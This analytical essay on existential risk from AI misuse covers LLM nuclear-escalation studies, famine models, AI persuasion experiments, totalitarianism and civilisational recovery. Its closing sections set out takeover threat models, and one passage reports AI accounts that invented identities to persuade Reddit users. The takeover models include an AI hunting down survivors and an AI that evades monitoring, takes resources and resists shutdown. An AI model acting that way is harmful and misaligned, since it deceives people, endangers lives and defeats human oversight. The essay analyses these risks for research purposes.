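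Nuclear use was much rarer in a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The study collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, and threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model.

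The studies' formats partly explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked models for one decision at a time, while Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 33% chance of choosing it at least once in 20 decisions. The studies also used different models, and the conflicts in Payne's study had large rewards for winning, so neither set of numbers is an estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

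Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model provided it. Rewording the question could also help. When the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points.

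Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices. Both cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, though that exercise had no nuclear options. This gives some reason to worry about a leader who relies on advice from language models, but it is weak evidence about what leaders would do, because they are also influenced by their generals, their allies and their own fear of dying.

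### How many people could starve

In a large nuclear war, burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effect on crops, livestock and fisheries in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

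| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without enough food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The researchers estimated deaths by working out how many people each country could keep alive on its remaining food and assuming that everyone else would starve. They also assumed that countries would stop trading food. In the largest war, crop production fell by about 90% within three to four years. The model used 2010 population figures, so the 5.3 billion people who starved were about four in five. If the same share starved today, about 1.6 billion people would survive. Australia and New Zealand did much better than most countries in the model because they grow a large surplus of food and are far from where the soot would rise.

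Scientists disagree most about the soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Alan Robock (one of Xia's co-authors) and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with far less to burn than a dense city. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found major uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the effects on society.

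Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. People might save many lives by keeping trade open, switching to crops that tolerate cold, or producing food from seaweed and other sources that need less sunlight. But the model left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the breakdown of government, any of which could make the famine worse.

Even the highest estimate falls far short of extinction. It leaves 1.6 billion survivors, more than 300,000 times a population of 5,000, which fits the RAND team's view that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. The famine could kill the rest only if it reached the places that can still feed themselves. A disaster this large could still be existential if the survivors were never able to rebuild, but the famine figures aren't enough to determine that.

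### Whether such a war would count as misuse

A war that AI made more likely would count as misuse only if somebody had used AI to do harm on purpose.

| How the war begins | Who intends mass killing | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A government uses AI to plan a nuclear attack it has decided to make | The government | Misuse |
| A group uses AI to fake a warning so that two states destroy each other | The group | Misuse |
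| A faulty AI system reports an attack, and a leader retaliates | Nobody, until the false report | Mistake |
| Rivals adopt faster AI systems and have too little time to stop a crisis | Nobody, until the crisis | Structural risk |

The false report is the hardest case to classify, because the leader deliberately orders the retaliation. But the leader is responding to an attack that never happened, and the system has failed to do what its users wanted. Better testing might have prevented that war, but it would not stop a group from faking a warning. This is a good reason to distinguish the two cases, even though the missiles would do the same damage. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses a broader definition of misuse that would include all four cases, which partly explains why it ranks war as the greatest misuse threat.

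An estimate of the risk from misuse should also leave out wars that would have happened without AI. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year without AI and 1.2% with it, and half of the increase came from deliberate misuse. Misuse would then account for 0.1 percentage points, and attributing the whole 1.2% to it would overstate the risk from misuse twelvefold.

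## Mass manipulation and the loss of shared truth

False beliefs cause deaths only through what people do, or fail to do, because of them. Anyone who thinks mass manipulation could cause an existential catastrophe therefore has to explain how successful manipulation would lead to one. It might start a war, or damage a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, so that the society fails to deal with some other danger. It might also keep a regime in power forever by controlling what everyone believes.

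All three depend on how much AI can change people's minds, and for how long. Researchers have mostly measured persuasion, which Simon (2026) distinguishes from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. A persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator deceives them. The two overlap in practice, because a chatbot can give false reasons.

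### How far AI moves opinions in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize.

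| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers could close the gap only by slowing the AI down. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second. When limited to replies of about 55 words at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. The claims did not have to be true, and people who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

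The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people may behave differently when more money is at stake.

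In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a less obvious approach by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

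Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the underlying measure of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a smaller but still wide gap. Open persuasion therefore works much better, but people can refuse to take part. Covert persuasion avoids that problem, at least in principle, but it had very little effect in this experiment.

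### Reach, rival messages and control of the channels

Persuading a population requires people to receive a message as well as accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps. According to Simon, it estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is useful to a campaign, but it does not give anyone control of an electorate.

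Getting people's attention was hard in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot, to which only 1.7% of the voters replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, roughly the effect in Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift among all the voters it contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

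Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and an advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can. Linch gives a contrary example from outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich secretly used AI accounts on a Reddit forum for people willing to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of users, and the AI invented identities for itself, including a trauma counsellor. But the forum's members, unlike most voters, had come there to argue.

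Even successful persuasion mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

Opponents can use the same tools. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an A.I. bot shift our political beliefs?* describes an experiment, run before the 2024 American presidential election, in which people chatted with a chatbot for about six minutes. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and one that supported Donald Trump moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. If both campaigns used such chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out.

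These limits would be weaker if one organisation controlled how people get information. It could repeat its message before the effect faded and keep rival messages out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Velez and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of control. They controlled what one chatbot told people for eight weeks, but the participants could still read the news and talk to their friends. The small effect is reassuring about a single biased chatbot in an open society, but it is much weaker evidence about a country where the government runs every chatbot, search engine and news service.

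### Incitement to war

Persuasion that wears off in months, or perhaps even days, could still push a government into a war that it cannot undo. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasters urged listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours, and hundreds of thousands of people were murdered in about 100 days. But the killers also had militias, weapons and the support of officials, so the broadcasts were only part of the cause.

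A small average shift in public opinion is unlikely to start a war between major powers, because a few leaders make that decision. A manipulator would probably do better to deceive those leaders directly, for example with a fake warning of a nuclear attack. The experiments are of little help here, because they measured how ordinary people responded to policy arguments, not how officials with their own intelligence services judge a report. In either case, the existential risk comes from the war.

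### Whether a society could stop correcting its mistakes

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, spreads and judges reliable information. They held workshops on imaginary crises to see what might prevent people from making good decisions together in time, and they identify several trends that make such decisions harder. Information competes for attention, so striking information may get more of it than accurate information. Closed communities reject facts that challenge their views, and new technology makes it harder to tell which sources deserve trust.

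COVID-19 provided a real example in the same year. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that helped produce the report, describes in *Tackling misinformation during crisis* how false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made a united response harder. But International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that good information has never been easier to produce and spread widely. People also have to recognise it, and Hackenburg's participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones.

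AI can both spread and correct false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI that had been told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and it was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Participants rated it as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and the AI was much worse at promoting conspiracies when it was told to use only accurate information.

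Warnings help too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them reduced its effect by at least two points on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. A manipulator would not volunteer such a warning, so governments or platforms would have to require it.

These results suggest that people can still be corrected as long as someone reaches them with the truth. In an emergency, the correction may come too late. Suppose each person infected with a new disease normally infects three others, but careful people infect 90% fewer. If 80% of people are careful, each infected person infects about 0.84 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. If a campaign of lies reduces the careful share to 70%, that average rises to about 1.1 and the outbreak grows. A ten-point shift could therefore kill a great many people, but would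 be unlikely to cause extinction.

A society could also make errors for decades without any emergency, by ignoring a slow danger or punishing the people who point it out. This loss of judgement would be existential only if it affected every major society and never ended. Seger and colleagues studied democracies facing particular crises, and their scenarios do not show that such a failure is likely. Countries that make different mistakes can learn from one another, which gives a world with many governments some protection that a world with only one would lack.

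### Whether a regime could control belief for ever

A permanent totalitarian regime would be an existential catastrophe even without a war or pandemic. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century used far more violence than they needed to stay in power, and that they used it mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

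The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In a summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan considers whether this was inevitable or just lucky. Hitler lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But if freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind, and what the leaders learn may weaken their faith. Caplan therefore sees two main dangers: a technology that solves the problem of succession, and a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with.

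AI might help a totalitarian regime outlast its dictator. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could give an AI control of the army and the surveillance system, with orders to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. An obedient AI would not doubt the ideology or need to be replaced every few decades. But the regime would first have to dominate much of the world, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing.

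Caplan has since given a reason to expect regimes to soften. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he argues that a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the true believers after two generations. North Korea is a partial counterexample, since the Kim family has kept tight control through two successions. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan also doubts that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a regime like Orwell's. If so, cutting people off from the outside world may do less to preserve a dictatorship than the earlier argument implied.

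Estimates of the risk are little more than informed guesses. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. These figures are closer than they seem, because a 5% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century.

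Even a regime that lasted a thousand years might not be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Ord's distinction between a permanent loss and a "dark age". If people still had all their chances of a good future after the regime fell, its rule would count as a dark age, however terrible it was for those who lived through it. Caplan's 5% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe.

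It is also unclear how much such a regime would depend on controlling what people believe. A regime that could watch everyone and stop any revolt with automated weapons could survive even if most people hated it. Manipulation would matter more at the start, while soldiers, officials and voters could still refuse to cooperate. A leader would need to keep enough of them loyal, or divided, until the regime no longer needed their help.

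### A risk factor more than a cause

On present evidence, manipulation is better described as a risk factor. In the first two routes, the deaths would come from a war or a pandemic, and in the third a regime would also need force, or at least control of the institutions that could remove it. The exception would be AI persuasive enough to keep almost everyone loyal indefinitely without coercion. Persuasion that mostly wears off within months falls far short of that, but nobody has tested persuasion by a much more capable AI that controls every source of information.

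Manipulation can still matter a great deal as a risk factor, because it could make several steps towards an existential catastrophe more likely. A persuasive AI might recruit helpers for an omnicidal group, turn people against health measures during an attack, and set survivors against one another afterwards. If manipulation made an attack 20% more likely to be attempted, an attempt 20% more likely to cause worldwide mass death, and survivors 20% more likely to fail to recover, the total risk would rise by about 73%. The absolute increase might be large or tiny, depending on how likely a catastrophe was without the manipulation.

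## Whether survivors would rebuild

The last factor in the chain is the probability that people who survive worldwide mass death later die out or never recover. Few people have studied it. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez, a researcher, may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. By her own account, she spent no more than ten hours on any one part of her main analysis, and only about an hour on some parts. Her conclusions are educated guesses based partly on arithmetic that anyone can check.

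### How few people are enough

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of each sex. A population of 1,000 would be only one in 8.2 million of the people alive today. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but might still survive. The roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

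The total number of survivors could be far above the minimum while every group was below it. If 820,000 people survived in bands of ten, there would be 82,000 bands, each too small to last alone. Rodriguez estimates that a band would typically have to search an area the size of Oxfordshire to find another, or one the size of the San Francisco Bay Area if each group had 100 people. This assumes that survivors are spread evenly, that no sea or mountain range is in the way, and that the groups want to meet. After a biological attack, they might avoid strangers for fear of infection. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation, because larger communities can divide up work and produce more.

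Having many separate groups also protects the species. If there are *n* groups, and each has the same independent chance *p* of dying out, then:

P(all groups die out) = pⁿ

Suppose 820,000 survivors live in 820 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about one in 3,800. If the survivors live in 82 groups of 10,000 instead, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the risk of extinction rises to 44%. But a group of 10,000 should be much harder to wipe out. Rodriguez would put its chance of dying out at 90% at most, which lowers the risk of extinction to about one in 5,600.

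The weak point of these calculations is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 2% chance of something that killed every group, such as a disease that persisted in wild animals everywhere, the risk of extinction would be at least 2% however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that shared dangers would make them too optimistic.

She judges extinction within about a generation to be "exceedingly unlikely" after a catastrophe that kills 50% of people, "very unlikely" after one that kills 90%, and "fairly unlikely" after one that kills 99.99%, even if the last two catastrophes also wreck infrastructure and cool the climate. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. That threshold is well above the minimum needed for genetic diversity, because failed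 harvests, storms and disease could kill off so small a population.

### Food and lost skills

City dwellers might struggle to survive after a collapse, since most people in rich countries have never grown their own food. Similarly, European explorers often died in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition, for example, slowly died after being stranded in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

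Rodriguez replies that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of the survivors among them to be able to keep farming. She adds that everyone else would have what the writer Lewis Dartnell calls a grace period, living on leftover supplies while they learned to support themselves. The explorers had no books about the places where they were stranded, but Rodriguez found nearly all the knowledge they had lacked in a popular survival handbook.

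The fewer people survived, the longer the remaining supplies would last. Rodriguez estimates that they would last billions of people several months to a year, and she expects violent competition for them. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would last at least 50 years if they didn't spoil. Many would spoil, but even a decade would give survivors a long time to learn to farm.

Some readers thought she was too pessimistic about the milder cases. One commenter argued that if half of all people died and nothing else was damaged, the survivors would need half as much food and could run the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. Another replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, and that modern crops may do badly without artificial fertiliser and pesticides. These problems matter most while the disease is still spreading, and are a reason to expect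 a terrible few years but not a permanent collapse.

Industrial skills are harder to keep than farming skills. In a small population, each craft has few teachers, and knowledge can disappear when they die. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Pacific islanders who had lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Books make such losses less likely, since the world has about 2.6 million libraries and paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. Books can't teach everything, but survivors would also have engines, generators and tools to take apart, and would know from the start that such things were possible.

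### What past disasters suggest

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. One of his examples is Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. Some trains were running again within days, and the population recovered within about a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. Europe after the Black Death is a better comparison because the plague struck most of the continent. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover.

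The worst known case, the epidemics in the Americas after Europeans arrived, is less encouraging. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that they killed 90% of the indigenous population. The survivors' descendants still live there, but conquerors destroyed the largest indigenous states. After a worldwide catastrophe, there would be no untouched continent to send either conquerors or aid.

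These examples are good evidence that people can survive enormous losses, but weaker evidence that they would rebuild an industrial society. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread. Historians disagree about whether it was likely or depended on luck. Even if it did depend on luck, survivors would need much less of it, because they would not have to invent everything again.

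### Whether there would be enough fuel

Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. MacAskill considers this one of the more serious obstacles to recovery and a reason to leave the remaining accessible coal in the ground. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a society starting again would have to develop along a different path.

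Survivors could use charcoal instead of fossil fuels. In an essay quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell writes that it is hard to reach blast furnace temperatures with concentrated sunlight, so industry would have to burn something, but not necessarily fossil fuel. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. Survivors would also need less heat than the first industrial societies, because they could melt down the steel in abandoned buildings and cars instead of smelting ore. Rivers could supply electricity. But charcoal requires a lot of forest, so growth might be slow. A society that collapsed several times would also have fewer resources each time.

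*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates repeated collapses over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. In each, a civilisation consumes a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a delay, it starts again with a fraction of the original stock. In the "Wild West" future, the civilisation starts with 700 units and uses 1.5 a year, so it lasts 467 years if no disaster comes first. It then lies dormant for about 70 years and restarts with 70 units, enough for another 47 years.

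Across the ten futures, civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time. The rate of resource use and the fraction restored after a collapse affected the results most. But Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit their stories, not from observation, and in their simulation civilisation always restarts after the delay. The results therefore illustrate how depletion could shorten each revival, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is that civilisation would never recover.

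### Climate and values after the collapse

Rodriguez expects the worst cooling after a nuclear war to last no more than ten years and to be milder in the southern hemisphere, where some farming could continue.

Global warming would last far longer. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill's argument that it is hard to see how warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse, since temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics and frozen land further north would become usable. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Kemp and colleagues consider the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Survivors with few tools would find it harder to adapt than a rich country, but they could move to the best land because there would be so few of them.

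An attack that made farming impossible everywhere would be much worse. Mirror bacteria might do this if they infected crops. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether small groups could feed themselves by using natural gas to grow edible microbes. Most gas wells would support few people. Many American power plants could each supply enough energy for tens of thousands to several million people, but survivors would struggle to maintain the plants. Many arguments for recovery depend on people being able to farm, so they give little reason to expect recovery in this case.

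In *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers it unlikely that a collapse would be permanent or lead to extinction, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Warlords who controlled the food might found the first new states, and their successors might build powerful technology without any tradition of individual rights.

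That would be a great loss, but it would be existential only if people could never change those values. Brutal societies have changed before, and we can't assume that our own society would have kept improving without the catastrophe.

### What 10%, 1% and 0.01% would need

The table compares three groups of survivors. The second row assumes that people in every occupation are equally likely to survive. The third assumes that the population grows by 1% a year.

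| | 10% survive | 1% survive | 0.01% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 820 million | 82 million | 820,000 |
| Members left of a profession of 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Years to return to 8.2 billion | 231 | 463 | 926 |

In the first case, about as many people would survive as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. Some regions could probably keep power stations and factories running, because they would still have thousands of people with each important skill. To stay alive, survivors would mainly need food and enough order to share it. They would also have to restore trade to rebuild industry, since few countries make all the parts their machines require.

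The 82 million survivors in the second case could also feed themselves, but would find it much harder to keep industry going. A thousand specialists scattered over six continents might be of little use to one another. Great Britain had only about 10 million people in 1800, so 82 million could be enough for a new industrial revolution if several million of them gathered near good farmland, metal and rivers. But Britain traded with the rest of the world, and the survivors would have to rely on salvage instead.

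In the third case, the 820,000 people left would first have to keep surviving. They would need a few communities of at least 1,000 people, seeds, and enough distance between settlements that one drought or epidemic could not destroy them all. With only ten members of each profession, they could not run modern industry. Their population would take about 250 years to reach 10 million at 1% annual growth, or about 2,500 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the pre-industrial average. Their chances of rebuilding would then depend on whether anyone had copied the books.

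The second row is too optimistic for a pandemic, which would be most likely to spare remote communities. These have plenty of farmers and fishermen but few chemical engineers, so a quick recovery would be less likely even though survival would be more likely.

Even a very slow recovery would probably be complete before natural causes drove humanity extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. Over 10,000 years, that adds up to about 1%. The risk would be higher for a small, weakened population, but even if it were ten times as high, the population would have about a 90% chance of surviving that long.

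The population might also not grow at all. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard population models to examine the argument that preventing extinction should come before everything else. They point out that this argument depends on the population partly recovering after a lesser catastrophe. If families kept having just enough children to replace themselves, a population of 82 million would not grow. Plentiful land and the need for labour might raise birth rates, as they often have on frontiers, but this prediction depends on how people would choose to live.

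### Attacks after a collapse

Unlike an asteroid strike, a misuse catastrophe could leave behind people able to cause another one. The attackers might still be alive, with some of the weapon in storage. The instructions, and the AI models that helped to write them, might survive on a few hard drives.

The survivors would be hard to attack again at first. A laboratory needs electricity and supplies, and a disease would spread slowly among villages that had little contact. Rodriguez doubts that, if 90% of people died, groups barely able to feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction, or could reach everyone else if they did. She is less sure if all the survivors lived in one small area.

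Fewer potential attackers would also remain. If one person in a million belonged to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", there would be about 820 among 820 million survivors, 82 among 82 million, and on average less than one among 820,000. A group that planned the first attack and prepared to survive it would be an exception.

The danger could return as society recovered. One commenter on Rodriguez's analysis thought survivors might regain access to the weapons before they restored law and order or a balance of power between states. The commenter also suggested a partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups would still have working equipment. Others might attack out of revenge, or because they feared a rival would strike first.

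Repeated attacks would shrink the population in the long run only if they came faster than it could regrow. Recovering from a 90% loss would take about 230 years at 1% annual growth and about 2,300 years at 0.1%. If there were no regrowth between attacks, five that each killed 90% would reduce 820 million people to 8,200, but each would be harder to carry out than the one before because the survivors would be fewer and further apart.

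A more plausible danger is a cycle in which people rebuild cities, laboratories and air travel, and then somebody uses the old knowledge to cause another collapse. Humanity might survive but never advance beyond that point, which would be an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's sense. To escape the cycle, a recovering society would need good defences before it regained the means of attack, though it would at least know what had destroyed the previous society.

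Published work has only touched on this possibility. Rodriguez deliberately leaves out a second catastrophe, whether soon after the first or much later. Blanco and colleagues include random disasters, but they fix the annual risk in each future, so it does not rise when people regain dangerous technology. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for a failure to recover.

An estimate should leave out later attacks that would have happened without the original catastrophe, just as it should leave out wars that would have happened without AI. It should count only the extra risk from surviving stockpiles, weaker governments or scarcer fuel.

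## How an obedient superhuman AI changes the comparison

Survivors of a worldwide attack by humans could hope to rebuild mainly because nobody would come after them. A human attacker would probably strike once, might die from the same weapon, and would depend on the farms, factories and power stations that the attack had ruined. A hostile AI could outlast the attack, learn from its failures and keep looking for the people it had missed. This difference is the main structural argument for thinking that misuse is less likely than misalignment to end humanity, but it becomes much weaker if the human attacker has a superhuman AI that follows orders.

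### One strike or a long pursuit

Continued killing can make up for a weapon that leaves many survivors. Suppose an attack leaves 820,000 people alive, and something then finds and kills a tenth of the survivors each year. Ignoring births, fewer than 5,000 would remain after about 48 years. Human killers would struggle to keep this up because they would have to feed themselves in a ruined world and pass their murderous purpose on to their successors. A machine that could repair itself and generate its own power would not have these problems.

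*Extinction Attacks* describes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a biological weapon kills "almost everyone" and drones then kill the survivors. The drones would reach people who had isolated themselves, which disease alone cannot do. But they would need factories, fuel and repairs, so the attacker would have to control a working industry after the society that built it had collapsed.

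An AI might also kill survivors without looking for them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* compares a superintelligence that has taken over the world to a technological civilisation. Blast radius limits the damage from a nuclear explosion and antibodies limit a pandemic, but an expanding industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy. The side effects of that growth could kill people in remote places, even if the AI did not consider them a threat.

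As the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND points out, an AI that had already taken control could wait until robots had replaced every worker it relied on. Killing most of humanity would then no longer cut off the AI's own electricity, which was one of the main obstacles the RAND team found.

This reply assumes that the AI has already gained control, which may be the hardest part. A slow plan would also give people more time to discover it and, if the AI's control was incomplete, to stop it. But an obedient AI could also be patient. The Observatory itself says that an AI capable of taking control would be an existential risk because of either misalignment or bad actors.

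### RAND's four requirements in three cases

The table applies the RAND team's four requirements for extinction to a person with today's AI, a person directing an obedient superhuman AI, and a misaligned superhuman AI.

| Requirement | Person with today's AI | Person with an obedient superhuman AI | Misaligned superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of extinction | Very rare | Very rare, but the person can give it to the AI | Uncertain: depends on the AI's goals |
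| Control of key physical systems | No, apart from a few governments | Plausible, if the AI can acquire it | Plausible, if the AI can acquire it |
| Persuasion and concealment | Partial: AI can help persuade people, but a long project is hard to hide | Plausible | Plausible |
| Continuing without human support | No | Only with automated power, repairs and manufacturing | Only with automated power, repairs and manufacturing |

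RAND considered all four conditions necessary, so a person with today's AI falls well short. Superhuman AI might supply the last three whether it obeyed a person or pursued goals of its own. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps even unintentionally.

An obedient AI might meet the first requirement, the aim of killing everyone, more easily than a misaligned one. A misaligned AI could have goals that human extinction would not advance, or that it could achieve with less effort by leaving people alone. An obedient AI would have the aim as soon as its user gave the order. Few people have ever wanted to kill everyone, so the risk depends heavily on how many people could give that order.

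Some differences would remain. A human attacker might confide in a friend, lose their nerve or attract the attention of the police. If the AI asked for approval at every step, the project could move only as fast as the attacker could make decisions, and it would stop if the attacker died. The attacker could avoid these limits by letting the AI work alone, but would then have less chance to notice and correct its mistakes.

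The two AIs might also start with very different resources. A misaligned AI could already be running in a large company's data centres, with access to the company's systems and the trust of its staff. A terrorist with a stolen copy might have only a few computers to run it on. The copy would be just as intelligent, but it would get much less done until it acquired more computing power. A government or an AI company would not have this disadvantage.

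### Whether this route is still free of power-seeking

Carrying out an order to kill everyone would be a very long project. The AI would need computing power, factories and money, and it would have to hide its work and prevent people from switching it off. Instrumental convergence could therefore apply even when the goal is a human's. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an autonomous AI is very likely to choose dangerous subgoals while carrying out a task. It distinguishes an AI with the wrong objectives from an acquisitive AI, which pursues its objectives in harmful ways. An AI ordered to kill everyone could be acquisitive without having any objective of its own.

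There are two reasonable answers to whether this would still be a catastrophe without power-seeking AI.

On one view, human misuse of an obedient superhuman AI could cause an existential catastrophe without power-seeking AI, because the goal belongs to the human. The AI would gain resources and influence for its user, and give them up if the user asked. Martin's broad definition of misuse would also cover this case. Because the danger comes from the user's wishes, training the AI to follow them more faithfully would not help.

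The other answer is no, because the AI would behave like a power-seeking AI towards everyone except its user. It would evade their monitoring, take their resources and resist their attempts to shut it down. If the user died in the attack, there might be nobody left with the authority to cancel the order. The survivors would then face an independent machine trying to kill them, and it would matter little to them that a human had chosen its goal.

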